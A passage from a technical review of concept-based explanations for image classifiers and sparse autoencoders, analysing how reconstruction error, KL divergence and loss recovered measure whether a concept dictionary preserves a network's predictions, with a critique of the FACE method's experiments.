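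A small enough reconstruction error can guarantee that the label stays the same. In the example, the original logits differ by 1, and an activation error δ changes this difference by at most 2√2‖δ‖. Any reconstruction with a squared error below 0.125 therefore keeps the label. The reconstruction (0.75, 0.75, 3) has a squared error of exactly 0.125 and produces a tie.

With a fixed linear head, the activation error does limit how far the output can move, so the claim of "no control" is wrong, but the limit may be too loose to be useful. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests of ResNet-34 on ImageNet, CRAFT had a mean squared error of 0.451 per channel, which adds up to a squared error of about 231 per activation over the last layer's 512 channels. Even if L were only 1, the limit on the average KL divergence would be 58, while the measured average was 0.24. L would have to be about 0.06 for the limit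 to fall to 0.24.

The limit ‖W_hδ‖²/4 is tighter because it uses the actual logit changes. But anyone who has calculated these changes has already run the head on the reconstruction and can calculate the KL divergence directly. In practice, it is worth measuring predictions directly even if reconstruction error offers some control over them, because the guaranteed limit can be hundreds of times higher than the real effect.

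### Changes that the KL divergence misses

The exact formula also shows which errors the KL divergence can detect. When the logit changes are small, expanding the logarithm gives

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Var_p(Δ) = ½ Σ_c p_c (Δ_c − E_p[Δ])²

The KL divergence is therefore about half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its original probability. In the example, this approximation gives 0.142, and the exact value is 0.162. The variance equals ΔᵀJΔ, where J = Diag(p) − ppᵀ is the matrix of softmax derivatives used in Nair's proof.

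A change that raises every logit by the same amount has no variance, so it doesn't affect the KL divergence. This is true for shifts of any size, because they also cancel in the exact formula. The shift does matter if the explanation divides a class's logit among the concepts, because their shares then add up to the shifted logit instead of the one the network computed.

Activation errors are harder to detect from the output when predictions are confident, because the variance is smaller for the same logit changes. With two classes, the variance is p₁p₂(Δ₁ − Δ₂)², and p₁p₂ shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain. Suppose the original activation is (4, 0.5, 3), which gives logits of 8 and 1 and a probability of 0.999 for the first class. Rebuilding it as (3.7, 0.8, 3) causes the same activation error as before, (−0.3, 0.3, 0), and the same logit changes, but the KL divergence is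 0.001, about 160 times smaller than for the less confident prediction.

On a set of very confident predictions, the average KL divergence can be close to zero even when every logit is noticeably wrong. This is reasonable for a measure of how much the probabilities change, but it becomes a problem when someone reads a low value as evidence that the concepts captured what the head was using. Reporting the logit error alongside the KL divergence would show when this happens.

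The number of classes further limits what the KL divergence can detect. With a linear head and 4 classes, Δ has only 4 entries. Adding the same amount to all 4 doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend on just 3 differences between entries. If the activation has 512 channels, at most 3 of its 512 independent directions can affect the KL divergence, and an error of any size along the other 509 has no effect. This applies to one of the classifiers that Bhusal and colleagues tested, a ResNet-34 trained to sort photographs of faces into four classes: black hair, blond hair, grey hair and wearing a hat.

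For that classifier, the KL divergence can be zero even when the reconstruction is wrong in almost every direction. The missing directions don't affect the head's prediction, so an explanation of that final step can leave them out. But the low divergence doesn't show that the dictionary describes the rest of the activation, or that a concept lying entirely in those 509 directions affects the prediction.

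With more classes, more directions can affect the probabilities. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, up to 999 can, which is more than the 512 that ResNet-34 has. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last layer, so at least 1,049 directions can't affect the probabilities.

### From KL divergence to labels

A KL divergence of 0.22 is hard to interpret on its own. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on how much the probabilities can change. *Coherent set identification via direct low rank maximum likelihood estimation* (2023) gives the inequality for squared distances, and taking the square root gives

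‖p − q‖₁ ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q))

For the reconstruction that changes the label, the L1 distance is 0.562, just below the limit of 0.569. At a KL divergence of 0.22, the limit is 0.66.

Total variation usually means half the L1 distance, and *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) uses that definition in its version of the inequality. Bhusal and colleagues call the full L1 distance total variation. Their inequality is correct, but a reader who assumes the common definition could conclude that up to 66% of the probability may have moved between classes, when the limit is 33%.

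The L1 distance also leads to a guarantee for the label. Suppose class t has the highest original probability and class c is any other class. After substitution, the lead of t over c is

q_t − q_c ≥ (p_t − p_c) − |p_t − q_t| − |p_c − q_c| ≥ (p_t − p_c) − ‖p − q‖₁

The predicted label cannot change if the top class's original lead over the runner-up is greater than the L1 distance. By Pinsker's inequality, this condition holds whenever the KL divergence is less than half the square of the lead.

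In the example, the lead is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, so any KL divergence below 0.107 would guarantee that the label stays the same. The actual KL divergence is 0.162, which is too high for the guarantee, and the label does change. The 0.107 threshold is close to the best possible here, because a tie requires a KL divergence of at least 0.111. At a KL divergence of 0.22, a lead above 0.66 is enough to guarantee the label. A top class with a probability of at least 0.84 always has such a lead, because the other classes together have at most 0.16.

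Pinsker's inequality works best when the KL divergence is small. *On f-Divergences* (2018) describes its constant as optimal, so no version with a smaller constant would hold for all distributions. But an L1 distance cannot exceed 2, and Pinsker's bound reaches 2 when the KL divergence does, so it gives no information from that point on. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, ‖p − q‖₁ ≤ 2√(1 − exp(−KL)), stays below 2 and is the tighter of the two once the KL divergence is above about 1.6. It helps little with labels, though, because at that level even a class with a lead of 0.9 is not guaranteed to remain the prediction.

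All of these guarantees require the KL divergence for the individual input, but papers usually report an average. Bhusal and colleagues report an average of 0.22 for their method on ImageNet with ResNet-34. Over 100 images, that could mean 0.22 on each image, or 2.2 on ten images and zero on the other ninety. In the second case, Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee for the ten images, and the network could have assigned nearly all its probability to the wrong class on every one of them.

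The mean KL divergence limits the mean L1 distance. Because the square root is concave, the mean of √(2 KL) can't exceed the square root of twice the mean KL. The mean L1 distance is therefore at most about 0.66 when the mean KL divergence is 0.22, but the distance on any particular image could be much larger.

The mean divergence also limits how many images can have a high divergence. If the mean is 0.22, at most 11% of the images can have a divergence of 2 or more, since a larger share would by itself push the mean above 0.22. The same reasoning gives only a weak guarantee about labels. Suppose every image has a lead of 0.9, so its label cannot change if its KL divergence is below 0.405. Up to 54% of the images could reach 0.405 without raising the mean above 0.22, so the mean guarantees only that at least 46% keep their labels. The true agreement may be far higher, but establishing that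 requires the divergence of each image or a direct count of changed labels.

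## Adding a KL term to the matrix factorisation

A low reconstruction error guarantees little about predictions, so a more direct approach is to have the factorisation also minimise the change in predictions. Bhusal and colleagues did this in FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction), which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025.

### The objective

FACE starts from CRAFT's factorisation and adds one term:

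min ½‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F + λ · KL(p‖q), subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

As before, p and q are the class probabilities for the original and rebuilt activations. The weight λ sets the trade-off between a lower KL divergence and extra reconstruction error. With λ = 0, the objective is plain NMF.

For example, suppose the head with logits 2a₁ and 2a₂ receives the activation (1, 0.5, 3), and only two reconstructions are possible. The first, (1, 0.5, 2), has a squared-error term of 0.5 and a KL term of zero. The second, (0.7, 0.8, 3), changes the label and gives an objective of 0.09 + 0.162λ. The objective is therefore lower for the second until λ exceeds about 2.5. At λ = 10⁻⁵, the KL term adds less than 0.000002 to the second reconstruction's objective.

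The KL term in FACE compares class probabilities. Readers who know the NMF literature may confuse this with "KL-NMF", which usually means a factorisation that uses no classifier and compares the entries of A and UWᵀ by a version of the KL divergence.

Bhusal and colleagues relate FACE to task-driven dictionary learning, which Mairal, Bach and Ponce introduced in a 2012 paper of that name. Mairal and colleagues train a dictionary together with a classifier, so that the scores on the dictionary's directions help predict the correct label. FACE uses the network's own predictions in place of the labels and leaves the classifier unchanged. This suits an explanation, which should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

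The two methods also compute the scores differently. Task-driven dictionary learning uses the same fixed sparse-coding procedure for training inputs and new ones. FACE fits the scores U freely along with the dictionary, so nothing ensures that a new input's scores will preserve its prediction as well as the fitted scores do.

Bhusal and colleagues also claim that the KL term makes the softmax behave almost linearly around the reconstruction, but this doesn't follow. With a linear head, the logits are already exactly linear in the concept scores for any λ. The softmax's curvature at a point depends on the probabilities there, and the KL term only keeps those close to the original probabilities.

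### From multiplicative updates to gradient steps

The multiplicative update of Lee and Seung (2000) is a common way to solve plain NMF. It multiplies each entry of U by the matching entry of AW and divides it by the matching entry of UWᵀW, then does the equivalent for W. All these numbers are non-negative, so the factors stay non-negative. Lee and Seung also proved that the squared error never rises, but their proof doesn't cover FACE's extra term, which depends on the softmax and on both positive and negative head weights.

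FACE uses projected gradient descent instead. Each step moves against the gradient of the total loss and sets any negative entries to zero:

U ← max(0, U − η∇_U), W ← max(0, W − η∇_W)

The step size is η. For a linear head with weights W_h, the gradient with respect to one reconstruction â is

(â − a) + λW_hᵀ(q − p)

The chain rule converts this into gradients for the scores and the concept directions. For the reconstruction (0.7, 0.8, 3), the reconstruction-error part is (−0.3, 0.3, 0) and the KL part is λ(−0.56, 0.56, 0). Both parts push the first channel up and the second down. The KL part is always zero in the third channel because the head doesn't use it, so the fit there depends only on reconstruction error.

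The formula also shows how large λ must be for the KL term to matter. By Nair's result, the length of q − p is at most half the distance between the logits, and that distance is at most L‖â − a‖. Multiplying by W_hᵀ increases the length by at most another factor of L. The KL part of the gradient is therefore at most λL²/2 times as long as the reconstruction part. If L were 10 and λ were 10⁻⁵, it would be at most 1/2000 as long.

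Bhusal and colleagues prove that projected gradient descent converges to a stationary point if the step size η is small enough. The permitted step size shrinks as λ grows, because a larger penalty makes the gradient change faster. One inequality in the proof is incorrect. It implies that every step with a nonzero gradient lowers the loss, but the gradient can be nonzero at a minimum where some entries are zero, and no step from there can lower the loss. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, give a correct inequality for a related method. It measures progress by the distance between successive solutions and leads to the same condition on the step size. A stationary point can still be far from the best solution, because the problem is not convex in U and W together.

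The experiments used a different procedure from the one in the proof. Bhusal and colleagues ran Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry, with a learning rate of 0.0005. They set negative entries to zero after every step and stopped when the total loss changed by less than 0.001 between steps.

They used non-negative double singular value decomposition (NNDSVD) to choose the starting point. This method computes the leading pairs of singular vectors of A, splits each pair into its positive and negative parts, and keeps the larger part. This gives two non-negative matrices whose product already approximates A. On an older graphics card, preparing the activations and starting point for 1,500 images of one class took about 6 seconds, and the optimisation took 26 seconds.

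### Crops, whole images and new inputs

FACE fits 25 concepts per class. Unlike CRAFT, it uses only images that the network classified correctly. Bhusal and colleagues collected at least 1,000 of these images for each class, cut them into 64-pixel crops with a sliding window and averaged each crop's activations over positions. Each row of A therefore represents one crop, and the KL term compares the network's predictions for crops. A crop may show only part of an object, so its prediction can differ from the prediction for the whole image.

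The published KL values probably measure how well FACE fits its own training data. The paper defines them on the same matrix A but describes the results as averages over 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. That total matches ten classes with 1,000 images each, and the paper doesn't mention separate test images.

The paper also gives no procedure for scoring a new image. One option is non-negative least squares with the dictionary W fixed, as in CRAFT. Akash and colleagues use this for their own method, but it does not take the classifier's head into account. Another option is to minimise the full FACE objective over the new image's scores, also with W fixed.

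The two rules can give different results for the same image. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2), and a new activation is (1, 0.5, 6). The head from the earlier example gives this activation logits of 2 and 1.

| Scoring rule | Scores | Reconstruction | Logits | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67, 1.83 | (1.67, 1.83, 5.33) | 3.3, 3.7 | 2.67 |
| FACE objective, very large λ | 2.09, 1.59 | (2.09, 1.59, 5.27) | 4.2, 3.2 | 2.91 |

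Choosing the scores by least squares changes the predicted label. The FACE objective restores the original gap of 1 between the logits, and therefore the original probabilities, but it slightly increases the squared error and reverses which concept has the higher score. It can restore the probabilities only because it uses the network's prediction to choose the scores, so some of the agreement comes from the objective itself. Least squares is a stricter test of a dictionary because it doesn't use the network's original output.

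### Where plain NMF fails

To show why the KL term is needed, Bhusal and colleagues took images that ResNet-34 classified correctly and ran its head on the reconstructions. FACE kept every label in every class they tested. CRAFT kept only 40% of the labels for the "Train" class in COCO, a photo dataset of everyday scenes. For the dog breed "English Springer" in ImageNet, CRAFT and ICE kept the labels but had a high KL divergence.

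FACE's perfect agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the mean-activation baseline would also have kept every label. CRAFT's 40% agreement on "Train" is worse than that baseline, which uses no concepts. A plain NMF with 25 concepts should be able to do better, which suggests that something besides the missing KL term went wrong.

The main comparison covers ten ImageNet classes, five COCO classes and the four CelebA classes of face photographs. The table gives averages over five runs.

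| Network and data | ICE: MSE | ICE: KL | CRAFT: MSE | CRAFT: KL | FACE: MSE | FACE: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.497 | 0.220 |
| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.462 | 0.458 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.375 | 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.117 | 0.469 | 0.191 | 0.400 | 0.180 | 0.221 |
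| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.111 | 0.631 | 0.192 | 0.793 | 0.166 | 0.296 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.135 | 0.121 | 0.247 | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.022 |

FACE had the lowest KL divergence in all six cases. Its lead over CRAFT was small for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, at 0.020, and much larger for MobileNetV2. On CelebA, its divergence was at most a fifth of CRAFT's for both networks.

ICE always had the lowest reconstruction error. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, ranking the methods by MSE exactly reverses their ranking by KL. By contrast, Kůr and colleagues found that reconstruction error and logit error were closely linked on ResNet-50. Part of the reason may be that ICE factorises activations position by position, while CRAFT and FACE average over positions first, so the errors may not be comparable.

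The KL term isn't the only difference between CRAFT and FACE in this comparison, so some of FACE's lead may have another cause. CRAFT minimises only the reconstruction error, so on the same activations and with the same number of concepts, its best solution can't have a higher MSE than FACE's. But CRAFT's MSE was higher in four of the six cases, so either CRAFT stopped short of its best solution or the two methods fitted different activations.

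### What happens as λ grows

If the KL term works as intended, a larger λ should lower the divergence or leave it unchanged. This is easy to prove for exact solutions. Let R₁ and K₁ be the squared-error and KL terms of the best solution for λ₁, and R₂ and K₂ those of the best solution for a larger λ₂. Each solution is at least as good as the other under its own objective:

R₁ + λ₁K₁ ≤ R₂ + λ₁K₂

R₂ + λ₂K₂ ≤ R₁ + λ₂K₁

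Adding the two lines and cancelling R₁ and R₂ gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(K₂ − K₁) ≤ 0, so K₂ can't exceed K₁. The argument doesn't require the problem to be convex or the head to be linear.

Bhusal and colleagues tested twelve values of λ for ResNet-34 on 10,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the mean KL divergence and mean L1 distance between the probabilities.

| λ | KL | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ (five values) | 0.302 | 0.532 |
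| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.713 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 0.466 | 0.769 |
| 10⁵ | 1.744 | 1.545 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.866 | 1.579 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.867 | 1.580 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.258 | 1.364 |

The divergence rises where the proof rules out an increase. Bhusal and colleagues report these values as FACE's divergence at convergence, so the runs with a larger λ must have stopped far from the best solution. At λ = 10¹⁰, for example, reusing the solution from λ = 10⁻⁵ would have lowered the penalty by about 16 billion. That solution's squared-error term would be only about 127 per activation, based on the MSE in the main comparison.

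Several features of the optimisation could have contributed. The learning rate was the same for every λ, even though the step-size condition becomes stricter as λ grows. The stopping rule used an absolute change in a loss whose size depends on λ. The table may also report the divergence on different inputs from those in the objective, or with newly computed scores. The proof would then not apply, and a large λ could produce a dictionary that preserves predictions only for the scores found during the fit.

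The lower end of the table matters more because Bhusal and colleagues set λ there in practice. They used λ = 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO when they varied the number of concepts, and they recommend choosing λ from the broad flat region of the sweep. But the KL divergence at 10⁻⁵ is the same to three decimals as at 10⁻²⁵, where the KL term is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it away and the run is effectively plain NMF. The region is flat because the KL term has no measurable effect on the divergence there.

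Even in this region, an L1 distance of 0.532 means that about 27% of the probability moved between classes on average. The divergence of 0.302 is also higher than FACE's 0.220 in the main comparison, although both experiments used ResNet-34, 25 concepts and 10,000 ImageNet images. The difference is four times FACE's lead over CRAFT, whose divergence of 0.240 was lower than any in the sweep. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two experiments may have averaged the terms of the objective differently, in which case the same λ would have had a different effect in each.

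### What else could explain the gains

The starting point had a far greater effect than any value of λ in the flat region. For the ImageNet class "Golf", Bhusal and colleagues ran FACE from a random start and from NNDSVD. The KL divergence was 1.49 with the random start and 0.09 with NNDSVD, a difference seventy times as large as FACE's lead over CRAFT on ImageNet. The MSE also fell, from 0.74 to 0.44. Both runs included the KL term, so the term didn't make up for a poor start. If CRAFT and ICE started from different points than FACE, or used better or worse solvers, that alone could explain differences as large as those in the main comparison.

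There is also evidence that the KL term has an effect. Bhusal and colleagues compared it on ImageNet with the squared error of the logits and with the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), which penalises reconstructions most for giving probability to classes that had almost none in the network's original output. The forward KL divergence of the resulting predictions was 0.220 with the forward term, 0.279 with the reverse term and 0.315 with the logit error.

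At least one of the three terms must have affected the fit, because otherwise the results would have been nearly identical. But the paper doesn't report the λ for this comparison or include a run without an extra term. The forward term might have improved on plain NMF, or it might have had no effect while the other two made the fit worse, as larger penalties did in the λ sweep. The forward term also has an advantage because the comparison uses the quantity that this term minimises.

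Bhusal and colleagues also report that a small penalty, such as λ = 10⁻⁵, improved their deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet and COCO, although the same λ left the KL divergence unchanged in the sweep. If that gain is real, it must come from a change in the concepts that barely affects predictions from the full reconstruction. The loss curve for "Golf" shows the divergence still falling after the MSE has almost levelled off. The KL term could be causing this, but plain NMF could produce the same curve if the last small improvements in reconstruction happened to affect the head's predictions.

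CelebA provides the best evidence for the KL term, because FACE's lead in KL divergence was clearest there. When Bhusal and colleagues varied the number of concepts on CelebA, they used λ = 10⁵, which is large enough for the term to dominate the fit. But CRAFT also had a higher reconstruction error on CelebA, so the two methods differed in more than the KL term.

The main comparison lacks a control run of FACE with λ = 0 and the same crops, optimiser, starting point and stopping rule. Any difference between that run and FACE with the KL term would be due to the term. In the sweep, the run at λ = 10⁻²⁵ serves as this control, and λ = 10⁻⁵ showed no benefit over it. However, this can't explain the main results because the sweep doesn't reproduce them.

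Akash and colleagues, whose team includes the first author of FACE, ran the closest thing to a control for the KL term. They compared the methods on 500 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34 and 25 concepts. Top-1 agreement was 0.998 for FACE, 0.997 for ICE and 0.976 for CRAFT. Plain NMF, fitted to individual positions with no KL term, reached 1.000, so preserving labels on this network doesn't require a KL term. However, they don't report the KL divergence, and their plain NMF differs from FACE in what it is fitted to as well as in its objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term.

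Akash and colleagues' results on other networks also suggest that optimisation matters. FACE and CRAFT had the same agreement to three decimals on ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-50. On MobileNetV3-Large, a network designed for phones, agreement fell to 0.856 for FACE and 0.839 for CRAFT. Akash and colleagues suggest that fitting the scores and directions together doesn't converge reliably on such compact networks. Their own method sets the scores in advance from the similarity between image regions and text descriptions, then fits only the directions. It reached 0.999.

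On the published evidence, the KL term is a reasonable way to trade reconstruction accuracy for prediction consistency, but nobody has yet shown that it caused FACE's lead on ImageNet.

### Choosing λ and the number of concepts

A useful value of λ depends on the head and on how the code averages each term. With the objective as written, the KL part of the gradient can't match the reconstruction part until λ reaches about 2/L², which is 0.02 for a head with L = 10. Searching upwards from there in factors of ten makes more sense than starting at 10⁻²⁵. If the code divides the squared error by the number of entries in A but the KL term by the number of inputs, it multiplies the effect of λ by the number of channels, which is 512 for ResNet-34. Interpreting a published λ therefore requires knowing the exact loss used with it.

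The search over λ should start at 0, and each later run can start from the solution for the previous λ. If the total loss ends higher than it began, the optimiser has failed and the earlier solution is better. If the divergence on the training activations rises with λ, at least one run missed its best solution, by the proof above. A smaller step size or a stopping rule based on relative change may help. The choice of λ should use held-out images, scored in the same way as the images the finished explanation will describe. A sensible choice is the smallest λ beyond which the held-out KL divergence stops falling, provided the reconstruction error is still acceptable.

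Top-1 agreement is a poor guide for choosing λ. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on ImageNet barely changed up to about λ = 100, even though the divergence in the sweep had already risen from 0.302 to 0.476 at λ = 1. From about λ = 1,000, accuracy dropped sharply for "Cassette", "Chainsaw" and "Church" but remained stable for "English Springer", "French Horn" and "Parachute".

For the four-class CelebA models, λ could be much larger, up to about 10¹⁰, without affecting accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that a distribution over a few classes is easier to match. Counting the constraints supports this. With four classes, the fit has 25 concept scores per input to match only three logit differences, so it can often still reduce the reconstruction error. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there are 999 differences, far more than 25 scores can match exactly. Reducing one term can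 then increase the other, and a large λ makes the problem harder to optimise.

Bhusal and colleagues recommend 25 concepts, because their deletion and insertion scores improved up to that point and then levelled off. They tested 5 to 50 concepts, with λ fixed at 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO. Akash and colleagues' method already had perfect top-1 agreement with 10 concepts, so agreement can't help choose the number of concepts either. The held-out KL divergence is more informative. As with λ, the training loss provides a simple check on the optimiser. Adding concepts should never raise the lowest possible loss, because an extra concept can always have a score of zero. A larger dictionary may still be harder for people to read, and the best λ can change with the dictionary's size.

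FACE has other limits that changing its settings can't remove. It explains one class at a time, so its dictionaries for two classes may have no concepts in common. It also works only on convolutional networks. In their conference slides, Bhusal and colleagues list vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, as future work. They didn't test whether people understand the concepts, and they acknowledge that the KL term could affect how well people do.

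Akash and colleagues' test of their method on a vision transformer shows why the extension is difficult. They reconstructed the patch activations and found a top-1 agreement of 0.98. But this network's head predicts from a separate summary token, which they left unchanged. That token already contained information from the original image, so the prediction could stay the same even if the reconstructed patches had lost the information it depended on.

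## Applying the test and the KL term to sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It is therefore a classifier whose classes are these tokens, so the substitution test works the same way. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that SAE researchers still use, has 50,257 classes and activations of 768 numbers.

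The head is more complicated here than in most of the image experiments. For an SAE in the middle of GPT-2 small, the head consists of the remaining six layers and a final linear map, so its Lipschitz constant can't be computed from a single matrix. These layers also pass information between positions, so an error in one token's activation can change the predictions for later tokens.

An SAE computes its concept scores u and its reconstruction â in two steps:

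u = ReLU(aW_e + b_e), â = uWᵀ + b

SAE papers call the first step the encoder, which is separate from the network's own encoder g. Standard training minimises ‖a − â‖² + φ‖u‖₁, where the second term pushes most scores to zero. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest scores for each token. Unlike FACE, both kinds of SAE score a new activation with the same formula they use in training.

### Loss recovered

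SAE papers often measure prediction consistency through the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next in the text. Loss recovered puts the result on a scale from a damaged model to the original one:

Loss recovered = (ℓ_base − ℓ_SAE) / (ℓ_base − ℓ_model)

Here ℓ_model is the original loss, ℓ_SAE is the loss after substitution, and ℓ_base is the loss after replacing the activation with a trivial baseline, often a vector of zeros.

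Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) measured a loss of 3.139 for GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Inserting a standard SAE in the middle of the model raised the loss by 0.228, while an SAE trained by their method raised it by 0.099. If the baseline has the same loss as guessing uniformly among all 50,257 tokens, which is 10.82, the two SAEs recover 97.0% and 98.7% of the loss. The second SAE raises the loss by less than half as much as the first, but their scores differ by less than two percentage points.

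A less destructive baseline would separate the two SAEs more clearly. If replacing activations with their mean gave a loss of 5.139 (an invented figure), they would score 89% and 95%. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if they share a baseline. The plain increase in loss is easier to interpret.

Neither version detects every change in the output, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and substitution changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Decreases in loss on some tokens can also cancel increases on others. The expected increase in loss would equal the KL divergence if the text were sampled from the model's own probabilities, but on human text the two can differ.

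### Whether SAE errors do more harm than random ones

In the tests of reconstruction error on ResNet-50, real errors moved the logits much less than the worst possible errors of the same size. In 2024, Gurnee compared SAE errors with random ones. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the SAE errors had a larger effect on the loss and that Gurnee described them as pathological.

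Gurnee used SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs. Over 2 million tokens, Gurnee replaced each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original. The reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did, depending on the layer.

Two further tests ruled out simple explanations for the gap. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but shortening the originals by the same amount without changing their direction had almost no effect. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, so it didn't depend on errors accumulating across positions. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

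Random errors may be unusually harmless, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that SAEs make unusually bad errors. Gurnee raised this possibility with the example of a model that ignores half of its activation dimensions. A random error would put about half of its squared length into the ignored dimensions. An SAE error would put almost none there if real activations rarely vary in those dimensions. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the squared length of the part that the model uses, so this difference alone would produce a ratio of about 2. Random errors with the same covariance as the activations would make a fairer comparison.

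Later work gave stronger evidence that the errors are systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the SAE's error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Further training might remove part of such a predictable error, but predictability alone doesn't show how much the error affects the output.

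### Training on the output distribution

Braun and colleagues argue that standard SAEs have the wrong objective. An SAE with a limited number of active concepts reduces squared error most by describing whatever varies most in the activations, even if the later layers hardly use it. Their end-to-end SAE drops the reconstruction term, which FACE keeps. They run the substitution test on every training input and minimise the resulting KL divergence plus the sparsity penalty:

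KL + φ‖u‖₁

This objective does not constrain the intermediate steps. Suppose the next layer copies two channels and the output depends only on their sum. If the SAE reconstructs (2, 0) as (0, 2), the output is identical, but the signal in the next layer is in the other channel. The SAE might even learn to use a transformation that the original model never uses on such inputs.

Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version, which also penalises differences at the layers after the SAE:

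KL + φ‖u‖₁ + β/(L − l) · Σₖ ‖â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

L is the number of layers, l is the SAE's layer, and the sum runs over the later layers k = l + 1 to L − 1. In the example, the penalty would detect the swap, since both channels differ by 2 at the next layer. The sum leaves out layer l so the SAE doesn't have to reconstruct information that the later layers discard. If a third channel has no effect on those layers, rebuilding (2, 0, 3) as (2, 0, 0) adds nothing to the penalty.

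They tested the three types in the middle of GPT-2 small, each with an initial dictionary of 46,080 directions. The table gives the average number of active concepts per token, the number of directions that remained in use, and the increase in cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Active concepts | Directions in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Standard, sparser | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
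| End-to-end | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end, sparser | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For the same loss increase, the standard SAE needed about 2.5 times as many active concepts as the end-to-end SAE (69.4 against 27.5). Training the standard SAE on twice as much data or with a larger dictionary didn't noticeably narrow the gap. End-to-end training directly minimises the change in output, so a lower loss increase is partly expected, as a lower KL divergence was for FACE. The smaller number of concepts is more informative, although both objectives also penalise the scores.

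The concern about different routes was justified. The plain end-to-end SAE left activations at every later layer much further from the originals than the standard SAE did. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different directions, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce nearly the same outputs. Adding the later-layer penalty brought errors in the later layers close to those of the standard SAE and made the directions similar across seeds. This version kept most of the efficiency gain, so the penalty seems well worth adding.

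Braun and colleagues also asked a language model to describe individual concepts and scored how well the descriptions predicted the concepts' activity. At similar sparsity, they found no difference between standard SAEs and the version with later layers. The main drawback was that training took 2 to 3.5 times as much computing time as it did for standard SAEs.

### A short fine-tune instead of full training

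Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of this cost is avoidable. The method trains an SAE on squared error as usual and adds a KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The loss in this final stage is

½(MSE + α · KL), with α = MSE / KL

The code recalculates α for every batch, so the two terms always have the same size. It must treat α as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise α · KL would reduce to the MSE and the KL term would have no effect. Karvonen observed ratios of 50 to 1,000 between the two losses, depending on the model, layer and activation scaling. A fixed weight like FACE's λ could therefore work for one SAE but be far too large or too small for another. Equal loss values remove the need to search for a weight, although they don't guarantee equally strong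 gradients.

On the openly available language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the fine-tune closed 20–50% of the gap in cross-entropy loss between the original model and the model with an SAE. For Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen also compared the fine-tune with using the KL term throughout training on the same data. The fine-tune did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active concepts, in about half the time. With 20, it did worse and hadn't fully converged. Karvonen's full-length training also included squared error at the SAE's own layer, which the objectives of Braun and colleagues leave out, so the result doesn't show that a short fine-tune matches their method exactly.

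Karvonen tried several other corrections, including small trainable additions to the language model and linear adapters after the SAE. Each reduced the loss, but combining them added little, so they were probably correcting the same error. Even an adapter of rank 2, which can change the SAE's weights only in a very restricted way, gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Much of the avoidable damage therefore seems to come from a simple, systematic error that squared-error training gives no incentive to remove.

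Removing this error didn't consistently improve the concepts. Karvonen evaluated the fine-tuned SAEs on SAEBench, which tests how well SAE concepts work in practice. For SAEs with ReLU scores, single concepts became better at detecting known attributes, and interventions on concepts became better at changing one attribute without affecting related ones. But the SAEs did worse on a test that removes a misleading correlation from a classifier by deleting concepts. The results also varied with the type of SAE.

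### A better average with worse answers

A lower average KL divergence doesn't guarantee that every kind of prediction has improved. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) provides an example. "Decoder" here means a linear readout newly fitted to the activations, much like the refitted heads discussed earlier, and the method tries to preserve what such readouts could recover.

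For a matrix A of n activations, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty μ on large weights) predicts any list of targets y as K_A y, where

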